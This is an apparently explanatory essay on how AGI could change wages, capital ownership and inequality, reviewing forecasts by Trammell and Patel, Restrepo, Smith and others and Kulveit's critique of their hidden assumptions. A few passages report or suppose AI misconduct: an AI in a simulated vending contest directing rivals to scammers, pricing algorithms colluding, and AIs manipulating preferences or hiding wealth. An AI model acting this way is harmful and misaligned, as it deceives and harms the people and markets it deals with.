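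These claims suggest that institutions are harder to predict than technology, but ten claims chosen partly for their interest are weak evidence. The institutional failures also differed. Bellamy and Keynes expected changes that did not come, while Kahn expected the Soviet Union to last.

### What scored forecasts show

Scoring every prediction on a list is a fairer check. In 2002 Richard Albright published an assessment of the hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called very likely by 2000. About 80% of their forecasts about computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of their forecasts in other fields were. The list covered only technology, so we can infer little from it about forecasts of wages or property.

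Results also depend on who does the scoring. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made 147 predictions for 2009, and he later judged 86% of them correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong checked his predictions for 2019 and rated about a quarter true or weakly true and about two thirds false or weakly false. The later predictions were harder because they looked twenty years ahead rather than ten, so self-flattery may explain only part of the difference. Some predictions also came true late. For example, Kurzweil expected people to form relationships with artificial personalities by 2019, which is common now.

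Simple hit rates reward forecasters for predicting things that everyone already expects. The Brier score partly avoids this problem by scoring probabilities. For each event, it squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

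The psychologist Philip Tetlock used measures based on this score in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which covered 284 experts and more than 80,000 forecasts about politics and economics. The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Most of those forecasts looked only a few years ahead. Longer ones are difficult to score because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. In 1977, Kramer and Russett collected 5-year and 25-year predictions from 800 experts on international relations, but when they published *Images of World Futures* (1984), they could check only the 5-year ones.

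### Revolutions that did not arrive

Tetlock's results favour forecasters who expect things to go on much as before, and many predictions of upheaval have failed. In 1913 Thomas Edison expected films to make schoolbooks obsolete and transform schools within ten years. The historian of education Jeffrey Mirel told National Journal that people later made similar promises for radio, television and the internet. In 1996 the writer John Perry Barlow told governments that they had no sovereignty over the internet, but governments now tax online sales, block websites and order companies to take down posts.

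The closest precedent for current predictions about AI is a 1964 memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, *The Triple Revolution*. Its signatories, who included the chemist Linus Pauling, argued that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between jobs and income, and called for a guaranteed income for everyone. The number of Americans with jobs then rose from about 69 million in 1964 to about 137 million by 2000.

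But expecting continuity can also go badly wrong. In *The Third Millennium*, an imaginary history published in 1985, the Soviet Union lasts until at least 2800, but the real one was gone within seven years of the book's publication. A few people saw the weakness, including the historian Robert Conquest, who wrote in 1960 that the regime "must evolve or perish" because a totalitarian state would stop the economy from adapting. According to Bostrom, Robert Heilbroner claimed that nearly everyone before the eighteenth century expected material conditions never to change. That was a good forecast for most generations, but it failed badly once industrialization began.

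Predicting continuity can have a good record from year to year and still be a poor guide to the distant future. Suppose an institution has a 1% chance of ending each year. Someone who predicts every year that it will survive the next one will be right 99% of the time. But its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a prediction that it will last that long will probably be wrong. If a singularity packed a century's worth of change into ten years, and the risk came from the amount of change rather than the passing of time, the institution would have the same chance, about 37%, of surviving those ten years.

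Whether the record of failed forecasts of upheaval applies to machines that replace human labour depends on why those forecasts failed. *The Triple Revolution* was wrong largely because the machines of 1964 could do only some kinds of work, so people moved into other kinds. AGI, by definition, could do essentially every kind. The memorandum's failure is therefore a good reason to doubt claims that a particular machine can do every job, but a much weaker reason to expect wages to survive a machine that really can. Its signatories also believed that the machines of their time were different from earlier ones, so a forecaster who makes an exception for AI needs evidence about what it can do.

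The reasons other institutions survived earlier technologies might or might not still apply after AGI. Schools, for example, outlasted predictions about film and radio partly because they look after children while parents are at work. If parents no longer had jobs, that reason would disappear, though families might still want schools for teaching and friendship.

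## Extending today's economics to full automation

Most forecasts of wages and wealth after AGI start from a model of the present economy. The forecaster keeps the economy's institutions, changes a number for what machines can do, and works out who would receive the income. Anyone can check the steps and see which assumption produces which result.

### One number, two opposite results

The number is usually the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, written σ. It measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when workers become relatively expensive. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using about 20% more machines per worker, σ is 2. If they use only about 5% more, σ is 0.5.

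The standard production function with a constant elasticity gives output *Y* from capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight *a* sets how much capital counts. If competition pays workers and owners what their last unit adds to output, the capital share is:

*aK*^ρ / [*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ]

Suppose *a* is 0.35, labour stays fixed at 1, and capital grows from 1 to 100. The capital share starts at 35% whatever the elasticity σ. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so *K*^ρ falls to 0.01 and the capital share falls to 0.0035/0.6535, or about 0.5%. If σ is 2, ρ is ½, so *K*^ρ rises to 10 and the share rises to 3.5/4.15, or about 84%.

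| | Start | Capital × 100, σ = 0.5 | Capital × 100, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.53 | 17.2 |
| Capital share | 35% | 0.5% | 84% |
| Owners' income | 0.35 | 0.008 | 14.5 |
| Wages | 0.65 | 1.52 | 2.70 |

When σ is 0.5, capital owners have a hundred times as much capital but earn about a fortieth of what they used to. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare them to owners of desert oases. Each gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. When σ is 2, wages rise more than when σ is 0.5, even though workers' share of income falls to 16%.

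Most evidence puts the real economy in the first case. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. A bakery with one baker, for example, gets little from a third oven. Under full automation, the owner could buy a robot baker with each new oven. Capital would then stay useful as it accumulates, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit it. In the formula, σ would be above 1.

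### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income goes to capital, people's incomes depend on how much of it they own. In December 2024, L Rudolf L argued in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that people's relative wealth would become fixed. At present, people with little money sometimes beat people with plenty, because talent is hard to buy. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, flew before the well-funded Samuel Langley. Investors struggle to recognise talent, and talented people often care more about a project than about pay. But once an AI had performed well, anyone who could afford the computing could run copies of it. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of companies without having to find human founders.

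Rudolf expects most other ways of getting ahead through work to disappear too, though politics may remain one because voters might insist on human politicians. He doubts that governments would reduce inequality. The history book *The Great Leveler* concludes that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Rudolf's best case resembles a richer, more unequal and static Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives well, but people without capital have little chance of changing anything outside their own circle.

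Trammell and Patel expect wealth inequality to keep growing under full automation. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow unless redistribution or a shock such as a major war reverses it. They think he was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages, but would be right about an automated economy.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. So if all income came from capital, and everyone's wealth were equally productive, income inequality would rise to about 0.75. But most of poorer people's wealth is in assets that contribute little to automated production. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans,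 and an ordinary house doesn't help make robots. Company shares probably would become more productive, and the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%. The Gini coefficient for shares is above 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

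It would not settle there if some people saved more than others. Suppose a woman and a man inherit equal fortunes, and she saves 90% of her income while he saves 60%. If both earn a return of 5% a year, she will be about twice as rich as him after fifty years. If both earn 30%, she will be about 39 times as rich. At a 30% return, she would overtake him within 32 years even if she had started with a tenth of his fortune. Ranks would therefore stay frozen, as in Rudolf's account, only if people saved at similar rates. But the gap between people who own some capital and people who own none would be nearly impossible to cross, because those without capital would have little income to save.

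Rich people may also earn higher returns, because some of the best investments are open only to them. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the increase mainly to the growing importance of secret technology, which small investors cannot assess. Trammell sounded less worried in the June 2026 podcast with Patel and Alex Imas. He pointed out that private companies are still a small part of the market, and that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public soon.

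Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich countries on average, largely by importing machines and methods that made their underused workers more productive. If machines needed no workers, a large workforce would no longer attract investment. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income.

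Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. It would have to be global because capital can move. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she can put all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, she would have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax after around a decade, but at a 100% return this would take no more than a year. A country that refused to join the tax might also attract so much capital that it outgrew all the others combined, and then nobody could force it to join.

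### What a worker would earn

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a more exact result for wages. AGI in this model means that some finite amount of computing could do any given kind of work. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing (producing energy, for example), from supplementary work such as crafts or hospitality, which does not. He assumes that computing power grows without limit. In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, the argument runs as follows:

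1. The number of workers is fixed, so people alone cannot keep expanding any kind of bottleneck work. Computers eventually do some of every kind.
2. From then on, an hour of human work is worth the computing it saves. Output becomes a sum, *Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the available computing power, *H* is the computing it would take to replace all workers, and *A* is what one unit of computing produces.
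3. Wages add up to *AH*, which stays constant while *AQ* grows. The labour share is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which tends to zero.

Suppose the computing needed to do an accountant's work for a year could instead produce £40,000 worth of something else. Nobody will then pay the accountant more than £40,000, however rich the economy becomes. If better software halves the computing required, the limit falls to £20,000. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than its own limit, because otherwise it would be worth automating.

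The fall in the labour share could take a long time to begin. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second, and uses estimates of the human brain's computing power to value human work. If each brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, eight billion people perform 8 × 10²⁵, so computing capacity would have to grow about 80,000-fold before the labour share fell to half. But a brain's computing power is a crude guide to what a job requires. A program that keeps accounts does not need to do everything an accountant's brain does, so the true threshold may be much lower.

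Restrepo also shows that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much as a group. Individual workers could still earn less, since those with a rare skill could suddenly lose the extra pay it brought them. The argument also fails if the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for land or energy. Restrepo replies that wages and income from land together would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could be worse off.

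In an extended version, computers also do scientific research. This makes growth faster, but it explodes only if the supply of computing explodes too. The model therefore describes an economy with AGI better than it describes a singularity.

### Paying for a human being

These results assume that buyers don't mind whether a person or a machine did the work. The technology analyst Ben Thompson disputes this in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He expects people to keep wanting human performers, artists and lovers, and to pay for work because a human did it. He also notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later, when most of the others had jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. The farming precedent is good evidence that new wants appear, but farm workers, like the workers *The Triple Revolution* was concerned with, moved into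 jobs that machines could not yet do.

*What will be scarce?* (Imas, 2026) offers more direct evidence. Imas uses "relational sector" to mean the part of the economy where human involvement is part of what people pay for, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality. He cites an estimate that over 75% of past shifts between sectors happened because people became richer and wanted different things, and only about a quarter because automated goods became cheaper. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a human but only 21% to one made with AI. Imas predicts that the labour share will remain substantial, but not that it will hold steady.

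Trammell shows how strong this effect could be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines people whose satisfaction depends on machine-made goods *K* and human services *L* in this way:

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^−*K*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*)

Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and humans at most one, so nobody needs human services to live well. People divide their spending so that the last pound spent on either brings the same satisfaction, which makes prices proportional to the value of one more unit. If *L* stays at 1, human services take about 9% of spending when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5, and nearly 99% when *K* is 10. Their share rises because machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing. Most growth models leave out this possibility because they treat all goods and services as a single "output", which people can either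 consume or turn into new machines.

Trammell still expects the labour share to fall towards zero, mainly because machines would also invent new goods for people to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly everything on singers. But people invented cars and smartphones, and singers' share of spending is still tiny. Human services also take up time, so a rich person may decline even a free concert if something better is on offer that evening. And some owners may never feel they have enough capital. If they save the most, they will eventually own nearly everything and spend it on more machines.

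Imas supports his case by noting that today's billionaires buy a lot of handmade goods and personal service. In a comment on the essay, Trammell replied that this shows what rich people choose from the goods that exist now. The rich have spent more on such things since the Dark Ages. Yet people are now hundreds of times richer on average, and human performers still receive almost none of total spending. This reply is strong for performers but weaker for nurses and teachers, who earn much more in total. On the podcast with Patel, Imas said that economists lack the data to settle the matter, because nobody has systematically measured how much extra people would pay to keep a human in each service.

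### Whether capital would keep growing

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht points out that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. Unless machines replace workers perfectly, it gets there only if capital keeps growing without limit. This requires each new machine to earn enough to cover its depreciation and make saving more attractive than spending. Rapid progress makes this harder because new machines quickly make old ones obsolete. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year.

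In the production function above, with σ at 2, an extra unit of capital adds 0.35 units of output a year at the start, falling towards 0.1225 as capital accumulates. If capital must return 12% a year to cover depreciation and savers' impatience, it grows for ever and the labour share tends to zero. If it must return 15%, growth stops when capital reaches about 68, with a capital share of 82%. If it must return 33%, growth stops at about 1.2, with a share of 37%. However, Trammell and Patel have in mind robots that could build copies of themselves within a year, and their returns would be far above all these thresholds.

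Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as labour still matters. If savers require a fixed return after tax, a tax makes them save less until capital is scarce enough to earn that return again. In the 15% case, capital earns enough to cover 10% depreciation and a 5% return to savers. With a 50% tax on the return after depreciation, capital must earn 20% before tax, so it shrinks from about 68 units to 9, and wages fall from 2.30 to 1.09. The tax raises only 0.43, so workers would be worse off even if they received all of it.

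The example relies on savers who respond very strongly to returns. The people Trammell and Patel expect to own most of the capital may be the least responsive, because they save for the sake of having more. And when wages are already close to zero, workers have little to lose from the tax. Albrecht's objection is therefore strongest during the transition, which could last for decades.

### Comparative advantage and copied workers

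Another argument that jobs will survive comes from trade theory. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith imagines an amount of computing that can produce either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of engineering in an hour. A human doctor produces $200 worth of care in an hour. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there instead of in engineering loses $1,000 an hour, so the human keeps the job. She has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning that she gives up less by doing it, and everyone has a comparative advantage in something.

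The example holds the amount of computing fixed, but firms can run more copies of an AI engineer by building more computers. As they do, they run out of the most valuable tasks, and competition pushes the price of computing down towards the cost of adding more. If $200 worth of care takes a fifth of the computing in Smith's example, it costs $400 when that computing is worth $2,000. If the price falls to $300, the same care costs $60, and the doctor can charge no more than that for her hour. At $10, she can charge only $2, even though she has a comparative advantage in medicine at all three prices.

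Smith answers that a richer society finds ever more uses for AI, so computing never becomes worthless. But wages could still fall a long way even if computing keeps some value. In the introduction to a 2026 repost, he stresses that his hopeful result requires limits on AI that do not apply to humans, such as restrictions on data centres. Energy is not such a limit, because people need it too. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the land and human effort they required became more profitable in other uses. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

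The theory also assumes that it costs nothing to combine different kinds of workers. In the podcast, Patel suggested that future production might be organised around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. A human involved in such a process could slow it down, so a firm might not want one even if that person worked for free.

### The arrangements these models keep

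| Arrangement | Treatment in the models |
|---|---|
| Wage labour | Open: the models work out what happens to it |
| Private ownership of productive property | Fixed |
| Money and markets | Fixed |
| Firms | Fixed, or left out |
| Territorial states | Fixed where taxes come in, otherwise in the background |
| The separate human person | Fixed, though owners may live much longer |

Jan Kulveit and Zvi Mowshowitz criticise forecasts of this kind for their unstated assumptions about what will stay the same. Thompson doubts that today's property law would survive machines this capable.

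Some of the economists briefly relax an assumption about ownership. Trammell and Patel note that a state could own all the capital while AI entrepreneurs competed and responded to prices, so there would still be markets without private ownership of capital. Smith warns that AIs might come to own themselves, in which case the profits would no longer go to people.

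## Finding the assumptions a forecast leaves unstated

A model that keeps most of today's arrangements fixed can be right if those arrangements last. Readers can only judge this if they know what the model keeps fixed, and economists often don't mention it because their colleagues make the same assumptions. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues that most economic modelling of the world after AGI is irrelevant or misleading for this reason. He thinks the mathematics is usually right, so a model's value depends mainly on its assumptions and concepts.

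We can turn his criticism into a check with four steps:

1. List what has to be true for the forecast to come true.
2. Work out what makes each item true today.
3. Ask whether advanced AI would remove that support.
4. If it would, either widen the model to cover what happens then, or narrow the claim to cases where the support remains.

The forecast that someone with £50,000 in a fund of company shares could live on the dividends after AGI assumes, among other things, that the companies' profits would reach their shareholders. Profits reach shareholders today partly because people run the companies, and a court can punish directors who keep the money. If AIs ran the companies, shareholders might not be able to tell where the profits went. A forecaster could study how shareholders might keep control and add that to the model, or narrow the claim to "if shareholders keep control, this person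 can live on dividends."

Widening the scope of a forecast can lead far from economics. Kulveit says that if a question about property raises questions about government, and those raise questions about military technology, the forecaster has to consider those too. He accepts narrow models but objects when people present their results as forecasts of what will happen.

### Five things economists take for granted

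**Consumers are human.** If AIs owned capital and spent it on goals of their own, that spending should count as consumption too. This could happen without any AI disobeying anyone. Replying to a reader, Kulveit imagined a rich philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science. He puts AIs in charge because people would be less reliable guardians, and the AIs reinvest whatever their discoveries earn. Even if he later changes his mind, the foundation keeps growing, and none of its income goes to people. An economist who counted its assets as human wealth would overestimate what people have to live on.

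**People's preferences are their own.** Parents can change what a five-year-old wants, sometimes by manipulation but often by explaining consequences or showing her something new. She also knows so little that an adult could easily cheat her in a trade, which is partly why the law protects children. Kulveit suggests that adults may need similar protection from much more capable minds. One reader replied that liberal societies already restrict addictive products and leave most other choices free, so this protection might only need to cover a small part of life. Economists could still predict what people would buy after an AI had changed their tastes, but they could no longer treat the purchase as evidence that people were better off.

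**Firms have limits.** Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because managing people is sometimes cheaper than making a new contract for every task. A firm stops growing when managing one more task would cost as much as contracting it out. AI could reduce both costs, so Kulveit thinks we can't predict whether firms would grow or shrink. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives reasons to expect growth. AI agents could share information almost instantly and might need little supervision. Each agent's work would also produce training data that could improve the firm's other agents. Contracts between firms might become more expensive if AIs make fraud easier. Andon Labs reported that in a simulated contest between vending businesses run by AIs, Claude Opus 4.6 directed rivals to scammers when they asked for good suppliers.

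**We can count the participants.** If ten shops let copies of one AI set their prices, it is unclear whether they are ten competitors or one. According to Hadfield and Koh, separate pricing algorithms have already learned to keep prices above the competitive level in experiments and in real markets. AIs might also read each other's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. But if each player sends a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, neither gains by sending a different one, and they can cooperate even if they meet only once.

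A forecast may assume, without saying so, that capital and labour are distinct. Slavery already blurred this distinction, and AIs could blur it further by multiplying like machines while learning and making decisions like workers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) describes firms that turn computing power into knowledge work, so that the use of knowledge is no longer limited by the time of the person who has it.

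Whether AIs count as labour matters most when a forecaster predicts the labour share of income. Suppose 100 people and 900 AIs do the same work equally well, in a model where two thirds of income always goes to labour. If the AIs count as labour, the labour share is 67%, but the people earn only a tenth of that, or 6.7% of all income. The rest of the labour share, 60% of all income, goes to the AIs' owners, or to the AIs if they own themselves.

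### Ten assumptions at 60% each

Kulveit illustrates the danger with ten crucial considerations. On each one, the usual view has a 60% chance of being right. A forecaster who takes the usual view on all ten has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of being right every time.

This calculation treats the ten assumptions as independent, but assumptions about society are often true or false together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people stay in control of AI. If they do, each assumption has a 95% chance of being true, and if they don't, each has a 25% chance. Each still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten are true is now about 30%, roughly fifty times higher than if they were independent. One assumption can also make another less likely, which lowers the chance that all are true. Kulveit gives the example of an economist who says that comparative advantage will protect human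 jobs and also that firms can buy and copy AIs like any other machine. The second assumption weakens the protection that the first relies on.

The calculation also treats the whole forecast as wrong if any one assumption is wrong. But a conclusion may depend on only a few of the assumptions. One reader of Kulveit's essay pointed out that predictions of explosive growth or a falling human labour share can hold even if some consumers are AIs. If a conclusion needs only three of the ten assumptions, its chance of being right is 22% under Kulveit's figures.

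So the 0.6% figure is best read as a warning about how fast doubts can add up. Kulveit also roughly estimated the chance that all the assumptions in a particular work hold. He put it at about one in a hundred for Trammell and Patel's essay and about one in a thousand for *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He didn't show how he arrived at either number.

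### What Trammell and Patel's forecast needs

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz did much of the first step for Trammell and Patel's prediction that inequality will grow without limit by listing eight of its premises. Trammell and Patel state four of them openly: AI makes the world stable enough for fortunes to pass to descendants, capital earns high returns, machines can replace all labour, and governments don't redistribute much. Mowshowitz marked the other four as implicit. Trammell and Patel's proposal to tax capital adds one more premise.

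| Unstated premise | What supports it today | How advanced AI could remove the support |
|---|---|---|
| The world still supports human life, and people thrive | No other species can compete with us for land and energy | AIs could compete for both |
| People own most of the capital | Machines have no legal rights and no aims of their own | AIs that can own property could earn higher returns than people |
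| People invest sensibly | Investors can roughly follow what they are buying | Much more capable minds could mislead them |
| Others respect property claims of any size | States enforce them | States might lose the power to do so, or the will |
| A human government can collect the tax | States can find owners and punish them | AIs might be better at hiding wealth than officials are at finding it |

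Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows if all the premises are true. He thinks a world where they were true would have more urgent problems than how to divide wealth among humans. He also notices smaller assumptions, including that rich people will die and leave inheritances to tax, though a society this advanced might well have cured ageing.

Some of these premises matter more than others. If AIs came to own most of the capital, wealth could still be very unequal among people, but a tax on human fortunes would miss most of the money. If states stopped enforcing property claims, the forecast of ever-growing fortunes would fail altogether. The premise about investing sensibly matters less, because bad investors would lose their money to better ones, and wealth could become even more concentrated.

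Mowshowitz also finds it odd to assume that property will be secure while recommending heavy taxes on it. The two are compatible, because states already tax the property they protect. But doing both would require a government strong enough to tax people who own nearly everything, and neither Trammell nor Patel explains what would keep it that strong.

### Eight ways out of frozen inequality

L Rudolf L's prediction that relative wealth would become fixed is another good case for the check. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt it. All eight assume an end to wage labour, because Alexander accepts that AI would do all the work. The table shows what each reason assumes about the other five arrangements.

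| Reason | Drops or changes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI kills everyone | All five | None |
| 2. Benevolent superintelligences level out wealth | Private ownership, firms and states, and probably money and markets | The separate human person |
| 3. Governments tax the rich | None | All five |
| 4. Rich people split fortunes among huge numbers of children | Inheritance within small families | All five |
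| 5. People settle other planets | Today's states, perhaps in favour of planets with their own rulers | The other four |
| 6. Long-lived savers become far richer than newcomers | Inheritance, since owners no longer die | All five |
| 7. There is almost nothing left to buy | Most money and markets, and the firms that serve them | Ownership of land and old artefacts, states, the separate person |
| 8. People move into virtual worlds | Most markets for physical goods | The separate person, and some way of paying everyone an income |

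Only the first two reasons drop private ownership altogether, and Alexander isn't optimistic about the second. It would require AI companies to tell their AIs to follow the AIs' own moral judgment, when a company always has an interest in telling them to obey it instead. He finds the third reason, taxation, "pretty likely", and it changes the least. Four of the eight reasons mention a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. That requires money, someone to collect and distribute it, and a way of counting people.

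Apart from extinction, only the eighth reason could remove the separate human person. Alexander sees that someone would have to limit how many children people can have, because a poor person with a million children could force society to support them all. People in virtual worlds who could copy themselves would create the same problem much faster.

The sixth reason includes a calculation in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who saves half of it has $25 million at the start of the second year, while friends who spent everything have just their next $50,000. Over centuries, people alive before the singularity could become far richer than anyone born later.

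The example depends on the basic income staying at $50,000 while investments grow a thousandfold. Counting the second year's payment, the saver then has about 500 times as much as a friend. If the basic income also grew a thousandfold, both would receive $50 million, and the saver would have only one and a half times as much. Whether saving creates a new upper class therefore depends on a political decision about the basic income.

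Any one of Alexander's eight reasons would be enough to stop inequality from freezing as Rudolf describes, whereas Kulveit's ten assumptions must all hold together. If each of the eight had an independent 10% chance of happening, there would be a 43% chance that none of them did. As with Kulveit's assumptions, though, they are probably not independent.

### What economists can answer

One reply is that narrow models are useful as long as readers know what they leave out. The economist Brian Albrecht said he had no good intuition about what will happen across galaxies in a thousand years, and thought it reasonable to build up from the basics. Kulveit would mostly agree, but he complains that a paper's careful conditions get lost when people repeat its conclusions in summaries and posts. A reader suggested that Trammell could simply have stated that he was assuming well-aligned AI and surviving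 institutions. Kulveit answered that this would be too vague for a paper about who gets what, because it matters whose wishes the AIs follow. For example, the AIs running the philanthropist's foundation follow his instructions exactly, and people still receive nothing.

Another reply is that some economists dropped these assumptions long ago. Anton Korinek argued in the slides for *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018) that a "machine-only" economy is feasible. According to the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, his framework treats humans and AIs alike, as goal-oriented entities that use scarce resources and contribute to production. In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2026), he describes AI as moving from tool to adviser to agent to autonomous actor. Kulveit names him as the main example of an economist who avoids the mistake. But an economist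 who replied to Kulveit's essay says such work is hard to publish because reviewers dislike unfamiliar models.

Standard models can also give extreme results without any change to institutions. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham treats AGI as extra labour and supposes that the effective workforce doubles every year. With a labour share of two thirds, Cunningham's draft puts the rise in output at a third in a year, but the usual formula gives 2^(2/3) − 1, or 59%, if capital stays the same. Capital would then grow too, and output would soon roughly double each year until land, energy or minerals ran short. Cunningham suspects that many economists who expect modest effects are imagining something weaker than AGI. If so, their mistake is about what the machines can do, and listing hidden assumptions about property or government would not correct it.

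The critics' biggest weakness is that they offer no rival model. Kulveit's essay shows what could go wrong with a forecast but makes no forecast of its own about wages or ownership. Mowshowitz does predict that AIs allowed to own capital would end up with all of it, but this assumes that AIs would keep what they earn, whereas a fund manager today passes earnings on to the owners. Finding unstated assumptions can show that a forecast deserves less confidence, but it doesn't produce a better forecast. The rest of a forecast can also hold when one assumption is removed. One reader noted that prices could still function even if some of the traders were AIs.

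### Welfare and value without the old assumptions

Several papers from 2026 try to rebuild parts of economic theory. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, starts with the First Welfare Theorem, the main formal argument that markets work well. It states that when markets cover everything people care about and nobody can influence prices alone, the outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. The proof is short:

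1. Suppose another possible outcome would make Anna better off and nobody worse off.
2. At current prices, Anna's new goods must cost more than her present ones, or she would have bought them already. For similar reasons, nobody else's new goods can cost less than their present ones.
3. So the new outcome costs more in total. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so no such outcome is possible.

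The second step assumes that Anna does her own shopping and has her own settled wishes. Perrier describes three ways this reasoning could fail. An AI assistant might buy things for Anna based on an imperfect guess about what she wants. A company's AI might change what she wants while selling to her. Or AI-made certificates might make fake goods impossible to tell from real ones, so that both sell at the same price.

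For the first problem, Perrier derives a maximum loss of twice the assistant's largest error. Suppose the assistant never misjudges the value of a purchase by more than £50. Anna would value two equally priced holidays at £1,000 and £910, but the assistant might value them at £950 and £960 and book the second. She would lose £90 worth of enjoyment, and the most she could lose is £100.

Perrier's version of the theorem also requires deciding whose welfare counts. An AI can be a tool, a delegate acting for someone else, an agent whose welfare counts because it makes its own economic decisions, or a being whose welfare counts because it may be conscious. An outcome that is efficient if only humans count may be inefficient if some AIs also count. Perrier accepts that the three failures are familiar market failures, but expects AGI to make them far more common. Markets remain efficient in this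 version only because the theorem's conditions rule out these failures. The theorem therefore identifies the problems institutions would have to fix, but doesn't show that institutions could fix them.

In a second paper, also titled *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), Perrier turns to the Second Welfare Theorem. It states that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to markets. Perrier finds that the standard proof needs seven conditions in an economy with superintelligence. Besides a technical condition on prices, they are:

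- a settled rule about whose welfare counts
- protection for rights that money can't replace
- a stable rule for judging what an AI wants, if its preferences change with the situation
- no manipulation of people's preferences between the redistribution and the trading
- rules for minds that copy, merge or rewrite themselves
- a way to verify that the intended outcome has really happened.

Suppose a government gives every mind an equal grant on Monday and opens the markets on Tuesday. If an AI copies itself 900 times overnight, officials no longer know how many grants there should have been. If another AI changes what people want, Tuesday's trading may lead to an outcome that nobody planned. Proposals to tax capital and leave the rest to markets would face both problems. However, Perrier shows only that the standard proof needs the number of minds and their preferences to stay fixed, so some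 other method might still work when they change.

*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) takes up an older theory in which only human labour creates new value, while machines pass on the value that went into making them. Karl Marx defined the rate of profit as surplus value divided by spending on machines, materials and wages. If a firm spends 100 on machines and materials and 50 on wages, and its workers create a surplus of 50, the rate is 50/150, or 33%. If it instead spends 145 on machines and materials and 5 on wages, and the surplus falls to 5, the rate is 5/150, or about 3%. With no workers, there is no surplus and the rate is zero.

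This seems to contradict Trammell and Patel, who expect the owners of machines to receive nearly all income, but the disagreement is mostly about what "value" means. A bakery without workers would still make bread, which its owner could trade for other things. Song's result also depends on the distinction between capital and labour that Kulveit doubts. If AI agents counted as workers, they would create value too, and the profit rate would not have to fall to zero.

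*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) rejects both labour and price as measures of value. An AI-made medical discovery could cost almost nothing to copy and still transform people's lives. Ruan measures value by how much something adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. Who benefits also matters, and gains can't make up for losses below certain minimum levels. For example, a big improvement in entertainment would not make up for the loss of a town's basic healthcare.

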